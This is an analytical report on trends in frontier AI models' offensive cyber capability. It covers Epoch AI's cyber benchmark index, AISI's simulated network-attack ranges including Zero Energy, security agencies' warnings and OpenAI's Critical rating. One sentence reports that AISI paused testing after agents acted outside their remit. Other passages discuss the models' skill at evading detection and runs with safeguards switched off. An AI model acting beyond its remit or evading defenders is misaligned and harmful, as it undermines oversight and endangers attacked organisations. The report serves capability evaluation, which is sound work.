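### One jump or a faster trend

In May, AISI left open whether the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from the existing trend or part of a new, faster one. It later described those results as among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing models in 2023.

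If there was a one-off jump, horizons would again double every 4.7 months, and new models' lead over the old trend would stay the same. If the trend has become faster, the lead would keep growing. For example, if horizons now doubled every three months, they would double twice in six months. That would take 9.4 months on the old trend, so the lead would grow by 3.4 months every half-year.

We can't distinguish between these possibilities using two models released 16 days apart, because together they amount to a single point in time. They do make a fluke less likely, since different companies built them and their scores were nearly the same. The Decoder reports that AISI saw the new abilities as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, cyber ability should keep rising as long as general ability does, though we can't infer how fast from that alone.

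The token cap could have created part of the jump. If the April models needed far fewer tokens than earlier ones, many long tasks would have come within the 2.5-million-token limit at once, even if ability had grown steadily. Mythos Preview's perfect score on the long tasks fits this explanation, since an eight-hour task would usually take many millions of tokens. But if this were the main cause, a larger token budget should help the best models less than earlier ones, and AISI found that it helped them more. One recent model's horizon rose about sixfold between the two budgets, from 40 minutes to 4 hours, while the horizon at the frontier rose sevenfold.

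The July results favour a faster trend, though not decisively. They show that AISI's standard test had understated how fast recent models were improving, so a doubling time of 4.7 months was probably too slow a benchmark for judging the April releases. But a steeper trend line fitted to the whole year could still include a jump at the end.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the institute's hardest cyber range, and describes "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". Progress therefore probably did not stall after the April jump. But solving a range does not give a time horizon, so the result cannot show whether time horizons are again doubling every 4.7 months or are now growing faster.

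## Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks

AISI wrote that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded its trend, but did not say by how many months. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated both leads by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and comparing the two models with the linear trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

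In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached the score that the trend line predicted for early November. At the ends of the interval, the predicted date would be July 2026 or May 2027.

Epoch AI calls this index the Cyber-ECI. It is a specialised version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which measures general ability.

### Putting different tests on one scale

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long trend, because weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong models all score near the maximum on an easy one. Epoch AI addresses this with item response theory, which Lyptus Research also used for its time horizons. Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores alone, whereas Lyptus used the time humans take to complete tasks.

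Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The method comes from Epoch AI's paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind supported the research, according to Epoch AI's *Acknowledgements*.

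For example, two invented benchmarks might both have a slope of 0.2, with difficulties of 150 and 165. A model that scores 88% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one has a capability of 160, since the formula gives both scores at that value. Another model that has taken only the harder benchmark and scored 50% has a capability of 165. The formula predicts that it would score 95% on the easier one.

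A computer estimates the difficulties and slopes by adjusting the numbers for all the models and benchmarks until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A benchmark comes out as hard if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it.

The slope matters because a steep benchmark separates similar models well, but only over a narrow range of ability. Epoch AI gives the example of two general benchmarks with the same difficulty. A model's score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 index points on one and about 13 on the other.

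Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how the group now builds the cyber index. The first stage fits the general index's benchmarks and 34 cyber benchmarks together to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and slope. The second stage holds those values constant and recalculates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. A small penalty discourages extreme values. Without it, a model with only perfect scores would get an infinite capability estimate, because the curve approaches 100% but never reaches it.

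The index's scale is arbitrary, with Epoch AI setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The choice of scale does not affect a lead measured in months, because putting the two models 40 points apart instead of 20 would double both a new model's gap above the trend line and the line's monthly rise.

A straight trend line on this index is also compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on its general index corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the general index launched.

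### What goes into the index

The June version drew on these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Scoring | Where the results come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's puzzles | Solve CTF tasks in four tiers, each counted as a separate benchmark | Single attempts | AISI's charts |
| AISI's ranges | Attack two simulated networks | Average share of steps completed | AISI's paper and charts |
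| CTI-REALM | Write rules that detect attacks, using threat reports | Average reward from 0 to 1 | Microsoft |
| CVE-Bench | Attack 34 web applications without a description of the flaw | Single attempts | OpenAI |
| Cybench | Solve 40 professional CTF tasks | Single attempts | Public leaderboard |
| CyberGym | Crash programs through 1,507 described flaws | Single attempts | Public leaderboard, developers |
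| CyScenarioBench | Complete a multi-stage attack | Single attempts | Developers |
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 described flaws in V8 | Average share of 16 capabilities | The benchmark's website and data |
| ExploitGym | Run code through 898 described flaws | Single attempts | The benchmark's paper |
| InterCode-CTF | Solve beginners' CTF tasks | Success rate | Lyptus Research |
| NL2Bash | Turn plain instructions into terminal commands | Success rate | Lyptus Research |
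| OpenAI's puzzles | Solve professional-tier CTF tasks | One success in 12 attempts | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's ranges | Attack 15 simulated networks | One success in 16 attempts | OpenAI |
| SCONE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in 405 smart contracts (programs that control money on a blockchain) | One success in 8 attempts | Anthropic |
| XBOW-Web | Exploit web applications | Success rate | XBOW, a security company |

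CTI-REALM is the only benchmark in the index explicitly about defence. Most of the others test exploit development, so Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was as large an advance in finding vulnerabilities as in exploiting them.

The differences in attempt rules between benchmarks matter less than they appear to. Allowing eight attempts on SCONE-Bench raises every model's score, so the fit treats it as an easier test. Problems arise when models take the same test under different rules, which Epoch AI tried to prevent. When OpenAI changed the set-up of its puzzles, for example, Epoch AI treated the old and new versions as separate benchmarks. It also checked with Irregular that the CyScenarioBench results from different developers were comparable. On AISI's ranges, it used only runs with 100 million tokens, except for GPT-4o, which had stopped improving well before its limit of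 10 million.

Epoch AI also rescaled two benchmarks on which a perfect score is impossible. On ExploitGym, where 65% counts as a full score, a model that exploits 292 of the 898 flaws gets 50% instead of 33%. Any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results, probably because models were still far enough below the ceiling that the fit could offset a different ceiling by adjusting the benchmark's difficulty.

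The correction to CyberGym is less satisfactory. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the flaws had descriptions too vague to identify them, so it treats 95% as the maximum score. It suspects the true maximum is lower, because the instructions do not make clear that the model must use the flaw it has been given, and a model that crashes the program through a different flaw gets no credit. Anthropic reports that leading models cause some crash at least 95% of the time. Many of the remaining failures may therefore come from the wording of the task, and a stronger model would not necessarily avoid them.

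Reliance on developers' results is harder to correct. OpenAI's puzzles, its ranges and its version of CVE-Bench help rank OpenAI's models against one another, but they cannot by themselves be used to compare those models with Anthropic's. Developers can also choose to publish the results that make their models look good. For the general index, Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards. It ran none of the tests behind the June cyber index, though a good part of the results came from AISI, Lyptus Research and the public leaderboards.

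### The benchmarks behind the seven months

Much of Mythos Preview's improvement came from its scores on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench. AISI's ranges test a long attack across a network, while ExploitGym and ExploitBench test work on one flaw at a time. A model that was good at only one kind of task would be unlikely to make large gains on both, so this mixture is some evidence that the improvement is broad.

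The four benchmarks are not fully independent, because ExploitBench and ExploitGym both use flaws in V8. However, standard security protections are on in ExploitBench but off by default in ExploitGym.

SCONE-Bench provides the weakest evidence of the four benchmarks. Anthropic built it, and attackers had exploited all of its contracts between 2020 and 2025, so accounts of the attacks may well have been in the model's training data. Mythos Preview's score of 100% comes from a remark that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested, whereas most of the other SCONE-Bench scores come from a published chart. A perfect score also shows only that the model's ability is well above the benchmark's difficulty, so the index's estimate of how far above depends on the model's other results and on the penalty for extreme values.

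Some of Epoch AI's choices probably worked against Mythos Preview. In AISI's tests, only Mythos Preview completed the harder of two ranges, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI left this result out because AISI had not published the average number of steps. On ExploitBench, other models received the better of two scores for each flaw, one with prompts to keep going and one without. Epoch AI had no detailed data for the April version of Mythos Preview, so it used the averages on the benchmark's website.

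Epoch AI also left out Anthropic's own tests of exploit development, which came out shortly before the analysis and had no known maximum score. The results of those tests were consistent with the index. Earlier models could rarely use a flaw to run any code they chose, while Mythos Preview often could, even with little information about the flaw.

Models still had plenty of room to improve on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete multi-stage attacks. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored zero, so the test would be of little use for comparing them.

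The intervals reflect this dependence on particular tests. Epoch AI currently redraws each model's benchmark results at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the model's capability each time. If a few benchmarks account for most of a model's lead, the redraws that miss them produce a much smaller lead. Mythos Preview's interval is ten months wide, compared with four months for GPT-5.5.

Neither interval includes zero, so both models were probably ahead of the trend. The evidence that Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 is weaker, because a lead of 3 to 5 months over the trend falls within both intervals. Redrawing the results also cannot correct a bias that affects most of the benchmarks, such as one caused by solutions in the training data. If older models were tested mainly on older benchmarks, part of the apparent jump could come from the change of benchmarks, though the fit is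 meant to adjust for this by using models tested on both.

### Why GPT-5.5 looked level

When Epoch AI published its analysis, sceptics were arguing that Anthropic had exaggerated. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had been released without leading to a catastrophe. AISI's nearly equal scores for the two models on expert-level puzzles seemed to support them.

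Epoch AI's first explanation for why some people called Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 level is that they were judging an early version of Mythos Preview. The index treats the model's two checkpoints as separate models, and the early one is very close to GPT-5.5, so these people were right about the version they judged. The seven-month lead belongs to the much stronger April version, which participants in Project Glasswing received.

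A comparison labelled only "Mythos Preview" is also less trustworthy, because its results could come from either the early version or the April model. In the June index, for example, the CTI-REALM result is from the early version. A chart that mixed results from both would understate the April model on some tests and overstate the early one on others.

The other explanation is saturation. Models with capabilities of 165 and 170 would score 95% and 98% on the easier of the two invented benchmarks above, and 50% and 73% on the harder one. The difference in ability is the same, but the three-point gap on the easier benchmark could easily be noise. Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench and CyberGym, so they could not show how much better it was than GPT-5.5. ExploitBench and ExploitGym could, but they appeared only after the argument had begun.

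Of the two explanations, only the checkpoints can account for a real tie, because saturation can only hide a difference. In any case, the absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence about Mythos Preview if the released version of Mythos Preview was several months further along the trend than GPT-5.5. However, GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index, so it was unusually strong.

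### Scores since June

The newer Claude Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, and Epoch AI gave no separate lead for it. By October there had been a larger advance. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these scores on the cyber index:

| Model | Cyber index |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight, 6–7 months behind the leading closed models) | 160 |
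| GPT-5.5 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 171 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 171 |

Mantell and Stewart do not say how many months ahead of the trend Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra is. Comparing the new scores with the June trend line would not give a reliable figure, because Epoch AI has since added benchmarks and refitted the index, which can change even old models' scores. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

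Saturation is again a problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to OpenAI's *gpt 6 astra*, so only ExploitGym can still show improvement. Epoch AI gives a model an index value for a field only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. This excludes models with almost no informative results, but two informative benchmarks are still little evidence for comparing the best models.

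### A lead in cyber or in everything

A model could be ahead on cyber simply because it is ahead on everything, and the general index helps check for this. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the leading score on the general index has risen by 14 points a year (about 1.2 points a month) since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. If time horizons double with every 5 points, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, which is the same doubling time METR measured for models released since 2023.

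GPT-5.5 had a general score of 158.7 in April, when the trend line was at 160.1. That put it slightly more than a month behind the general trend, though it was about 3 months ahead of the cyber trend. GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version, was about 1.6 points above the general trend line, a lead of little more than a month.

The two indexes also differ on how much GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored 157 on the cyber index and 156.5 on the general one, and GPT-5.5 gained 5 points on cyber and 2 on general. The general scores are uncertain by about 2 or 3 points either way, so the exact difference is not reliable, but the scores do suggest an advance concentrated in cyber.

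For Mythos Preview the comparison has to be indirect, because Epoch AI's September data contain no general score for it. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, the same day as Mythos 5, scored 162.5, only half a point above the trend line for that day, or about two weeks ahead. Even if Mythos Preview had already matched Fable 5's general capability two months earlier, in April, it would have been only about two and a half months ahead of the general trend. More than half of its seven-month lead would still have been specific to cyber. This calculation is rough because the two trend lines cover different periods and both models' scores are uncertain.

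By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record on the general index from GPT-6 Astra's 169 to 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight days after Fable 5.2, also scores 174. The September trend line was at about 168 when Fable 5.2 was released and reaches 174 in April 2027, so the model was about five months ahead. The newest model used to fit the line was Fable 5, so later models had not raised it.

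A score of 174 was at the very top of the 90% range that Epoch AI's trend gave for the next leading model. Bogaart and colleagues called Fable 5.2's result "just one data point", but GPT-6.2 Astra's matching score makes a fluke less likely. Epoch AI had just switched the general index to a new statistical method, which moved the scores of recent models by about one point on average. The switch could change the lead by about a month, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

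In September, GPT-6 Astra was already about 3.7 points, or three months of progress, above the trend line for general capability. Its cyber score of 171 was only 2 points higher than its general score, and the same is true of Opus 5.5. Much of these two models' strength in cyber therefore appears to come from higher general capability, which is not the case for GPT-5.5 and probably not for Mythos Preview.

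The leading scores on the cyber and general indexes have also risen at similar rates since spring. On the cyber index, the best score rose from 165 for Mythos Preview in April to 171 for GPT-6 Astra in September. On the general index, it rose from about 162 for GPT-5.5 Pro to 169 for GPT-6 Astra. This would fit a single jump in cyber ability in April, followed by progress at the general pace.

The cyber index is weak evidence against a faster cyber trend, however. Epoch AI explains that it scales the index with the same two reference models as its general index, so both rise at the same overall pace. The cyber index can therefore show a sudden jump, such as the one in April, but not whether cyber ability grows faster than general ability over the long run.

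## AISI's simulated network attacks

In April 2026, an AI model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. In December, AISI reported that two newer models had broken through a better-protected network, also simulated by AISI, in every run they finished.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a simulated company network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Cooling Tower takes only seven steps, but its target is an industrial control system, which runs machinery in places like factories and power stations. The security company SpecterOps helped design and build both ranges, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI's thanks for the work.

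AISI counts the steps a model completes, so even a model that never finishes an attack gets a score, but the steps vary in length. In AISI's study *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best run on The Last Ones completed 22 of 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack. The run therefore completed about two-thirds of the steps but less than half of the work, measured in human time. The 22 completed steps would take an expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the other ten would take about 48 minutes each.

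In its April evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete the same range, up from 14, and did not explain the change. The later figure is the better one to quote, but neither is precise. They differ by about half a doubling, or more than two months on AISI's trend of doubling every 4.7 months. A time horizon based on a completed run would shift by that much depending on which estimate was used.

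### Ten times the tokens, six more steps

The study compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 at several token budgets. It found that progress through the ranges rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the tokens spent:

steps completed = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here a and b are constants for each model, and b is the number of extra steps the model completes when its token budget grows tenfold. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and, according to AISI's April evaluation, 16 steps with 100 million. Its b was therefore about 6, so each doubling of the budget added a little under two steps.

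Progress is logarithmic, so later steps take far more tokens than earlier ones. Opus 4.6 completed almost ten steps in its first 10 million tokens and only six more in the next 90 million. But AISI saw no plateau, so a score at 100 million tokens depends on where the testers stopped as well as on what the model can do. An attacker could get further by paying for longer runs, which takes no technical skill.

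Better models improved results at least as much as more tokens did. With 10 million tokens, the average on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, and each generation beat the one before it. That is a gain of about eight steps in eighteen months, slightly more than Opus 4.6 gained from using ten times as many tokens.

Models made much less progress on Cooling Tower. The newest models in the study were the first to complete any of its seven steps reliably, and they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps. No run got past the third step.

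The averages for older models are less certain at large token budgets. AISI ran Opus 4.6 ten times with up to 100 million tokens, but it ran several earlier models only five times at that budget and never gave GPT-4o more than 10 million.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 reach the end

The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, would have needed about a billion tokens, roughly ten times as many, to reach that average if it had kept gaining six steps for every tenfold increase in tokens.

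Mythos Preview's ten attempts varied widely. The three completed runs account for 96 of the about 220 steps completed across all ten, so the other seven averaged about 18. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. When Mythos Preview failed, it typically got only a little further than Opus 4.6 had, and most of its improvement came from the runs it completed. A few difficult steps somewhere past the middle may stop most runs, and a model that gets past them may be able to finish the attack.

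This checkpoint did not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range and may have had little chance to attack the industrial equipment, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks.

The later checkpoint did better in AISI's tests, completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement could be due to luck. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and had nine successes between them on The Last Ones, the later one would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. The successes on Cooling Tower make luck a less likely explanation, as does Epoch AI's finding that the later checkpoint was much stronger across other tests.

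Published counts differ on whether GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two or three of ten runs. The difference has no practical importance, because two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%, and three in ten with a rate of about 7% to 65%. On either count, GPT-5.5 was close to the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview, as it was on Epoch AI's index. It did not complete Cooling Tower.

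These results are hard to compare with AISI's time horizons. A success rate of 30–60% on The Last Ones, an attack that takes an expert 20 hours, does not establish a 50% horizon of roughly 20 hours, because an estimate from one task depends heavily on whether that task suits the model. The task also has a planted attack route, which an attacker could not count on in a real company.

AISI limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks. Models on the range faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI said it would build harder ranges because tests without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models.

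### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. SpecterOps worked on the range with AISI, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, reviewed the design.

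The main change in Zero Energy was that the designers tried to leave no weaknesses, whereas on earlier ranges they had deliberately left one for the model to find. They followed many standard defensive practices, including threat modelling (working out in advance who might attack a system and how) and an expert review of the security design, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Any route a model found was therefore one that competent builders had missed, which made the test much closer to an attack on a real company.

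AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a better guide to the model's usual time and cost than those figures, which headlines used.

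GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could still be below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty. Even 78% would be well above Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones, which is an easier range.

The two Astra models cost about the same per hour, between $10 and $11 at the median, but GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper overall because it finished sooner. Human testers cost far more. Sean Peters of Lyptus Research put the cost of a two-person professional team at about $30,000 a week, or $750 an hour for a 40-hour week. At that rate, $168 would pay for about 13 minutes of the team's time. This comparison includes only the cost of running the model and does not account for how long the team would have needed.

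Thesis9 points out a common mistake in some coverage, which contrasted the model's five hours with the five months that people had spent. Those people were building the network, so the five months don't measure how long skilled human attackers would take to get through it.

CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its ranges before. The missing route probably explains part of the difference, since earlier ranges gave models less reason to do research. But GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network and failed, so the range alone does not explain it.

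Sol's failures are less conclusive than the Astra models' successes. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, which is plausible because scores on The Last Ones rose steadily with tokens. Sol could not solve the range under AISI's conditions, but a model released about ten weeks later could.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, shortly before the model's release. It had paused its riskiest cyber tests after reporting in August that agents had acted outside their remit, and had resumed most testing around 1 October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026).

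### How far the limits weaken the result

The most important limit is that no security team was watching Zero Energy's network or responding to alarms, although it had automated security controls. In a real company, staff who notice an intruder can disconnect machines, cancel passwords and shut off the route the intruder is using. In the median run, they would have had 15 hours to do this against GPT-6.2 Astra and almost two days against GPT-6 Astra. The range therefore cannot show whether either model would have gone unnoticed, or kept its access once someone started looking.

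Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that this matters. It gives results for short tasks that each test one skill. In network attacks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. In evasion (avoiding detection), the scores were 52% and 51%. GPT-6 Astra was therefore hardly better than its predecessor at the skill that a defended network would test most, even though it could solve Zero Energy and Sol could not. The paper gives no evasion score for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be better.

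Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI, by contrast, thinks its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the Astra models, which depends partly on whether a model can attack hardened targets. The two findings need not conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed standard. A network can follow many good practices, as Zero Energy does, and still be easier to attack than the best-protected systems. AISI says that Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones, but that it cannot quantify the difference.

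The misconfiguration, a narrower problem, gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but their position was much like that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore poor evidence that the models can break into a protected company from outside.

The result remains good evidence that the models can get through a network once they have some access. The Last Ones also starts the attacker inside the network, so the mistake makes the two ranges more alike in this respect. Sol apparently had the same advantage and still failed, so the extra access did not make the range easy. In the next version, AISI plans to test breaking into a network and moving through it separately, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

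AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The results still show the models' ability, but an ordinary customer could not expect to match them. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk requests than the version AISI tested had. It offers a more permissive version only to vetted security users, whom it monitors. The risk to the public therefore depends heavily on how well those safeguards work, which Zero Energy did not test.

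Some features of the range may have made it harder to attack than a real network. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has less to search through but also fewer possible ways in. The models also had no internet access, while a real attacker could look things up and download tools. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because solving the range doesn't show the upper limit of a model's abilities.

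AISI's results on the range don't yet allow a comparison between developers, because AISI has tested only OpenAI's models on it. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI might not get to test either company's newest models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. OpenAI then gave AISI GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Claude Fable 5.2, which came out a day before the test began, might have done as well or worse. AISI expects to test other developers' models in future.

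### Why Zero Energy gives no lead in months

The Last Ones awards points for partial progress, so its scores can be used to estimate a rough trend. Epoch AI found that GPT-4o had stopped improving before 10 million tokens, so its 1.7 steps can be used as its score at 100 million. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps eighteen months later. A straight line through the two scores rises by about 0.8 steps a month and reaches 17.6 steps in April 2026. Mythos Preview's first checkpoint averaged 22 steps, which is about five and a half months ahead of that line.

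This estimate is rough because it draws a line through only two models and treats all steps as equal, though the later ones take people much longer. Weighting the steps by how long they take people would probably make the lead longer. Still, a lead of several months is broadly in line with Epoch AI's results for the models released that April.

The same calculation is impossible for Zero Energy because Sol scored zero and older models almost certainly would have too. A trend line through those scores would stay flat at zero, so it would give no later date of predicted success to compare the Astra models with.

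An all-or-nothing test can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an attack has n steps, and the model gets each of them right with probability p. If one failure ends the run, the chance of completing the attack is

P(complete) = pⁿ

A model's score over twelve attempts at a long attack can go from zero to perfect when its success rate on each step rises by less than ten percentage points. In a hypothetical attack with 30 steps, a model that gets 90% of steps right would complete only 4% of runs, and would more likely than not fail all twelve attempts. A model that gets 99.8% of steps right would complete 94% of runs, and would have about an even chance of succeeding in all twelve.

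Irregular's scores for short network tasks fit this pattern. Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. If Sol had a 94% chance of completing each of 30 steps, it would have only a 16% chance of finishing. In a real attack, the chance could be higher, because a model can go back and try something else, or lower, because a single step that the model cannot do at all will stop every run.

So the change from Sol to GPT-6 Astra could reflect a modest gain in reliability, a new ability to do research where known methods fail, or both. AISI's account of the models' behaviour suggests that a new ability explains at least part of the change. The scores don't show how large the gain was. They also don't put an upper limit on the Astra models' ability, because a much stronger model would also have solved every run.

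Models that always succeed can still differ in time and cost. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and it needed a little over a third of the earlier model's median time. If that pace continued, the time to solve the range would halve about every seven weeks. Two models from one company are far too few to establish a trend, and a faster computer or a different way of serving the model could also shorten the runs. But AISI could get a usable trend from the time and cost of future models' runs on Zero Energy, even if they all solve it.

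AISI's surprise is another loose indication of speed. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post quoted by Constantin that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". That phrase doesn't specify a date, so it doesn't show how many months early the Astra models arrived. AISI has revised its forecasts upwards several times this year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing.

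### What the security agencies concluded

In June 2026, before AISI finished Zero Energy, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that frontier AI could transform cyber attack and defence within months rather than years. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes this warning and reports that, by late September, software makers had issued fixes at record rates but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks.

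On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The agency attributed the rise largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but did not provide capabilities beyond those a typical attacker could already get.

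These attacks partly support the June warning, but they differ considerably from the Zero Energy runs. The Astra models carried out research on a network with no planted weakness, while the attackers mostly needed victims who had neglected basic security. We therefore can't infer much about the strongest models' abilities from these attacks, or about what attackers are doing now from Zero Energy. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, similarly judges that in the near term AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely to change their goals.

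The NCSC's language became stronger on 1 December, the day AISI published its results. Its piece by Peter Haigh is titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The agency called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

The NCSC's judgment is worth taking seriously because the agency deals with real attacks and knows how ordinary organisations defend themselves. But it adds little independent evidence about the models, because the NCSC had reviewed the design of Zero Energy and its blog post interprets AISI's result without adding a separate measurement. "Step change" describes how far the models have come, not how quickly they will improve, although the post's subtitle refers to the "unrelenting progress" of frontier models.

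NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a news release from November, warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It says cheap technology has left organisations exposed to old weaknesses that AI can find and exploit. Out of the same concern, the agency advised organisations in December to reassess their risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

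## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber capability, Critical, three months before AISI published its Zero Energy results. The rating is a judgment about what the model can do, so it doesn't measure the model's lead in months. But OpenAI based it partly on attacks against current, well-protected software, which none of the trend lines include. Irregular separately tested the model on other real systems.

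### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model needs special safeguards. It is concerned with severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of existing kinds of attack, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It is rated Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

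- **Zero-days:** with suitable tools but no human help, the model can find zero-days and write working exploits for them, covering "all severity levels" and "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- **Whole attacks:** given only a high-level goal, the model can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish.

A model could meet one condition without the other, since exploiting software and crossing a network take different skills.

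The threshold does not quantify "many" or define "hardened". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends a rating and OpenAI's leadership decides, so the rating is an expert judgment informed by test scores.

A model rated High needs safeguards before release, while one rated Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Under the 2025 framework, the company must halt further development until it has specified what Critical-level safeguards must achieve.

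### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI first said that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. It had concluded the night before, after a few days of evaluations, that it could not rule this out. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

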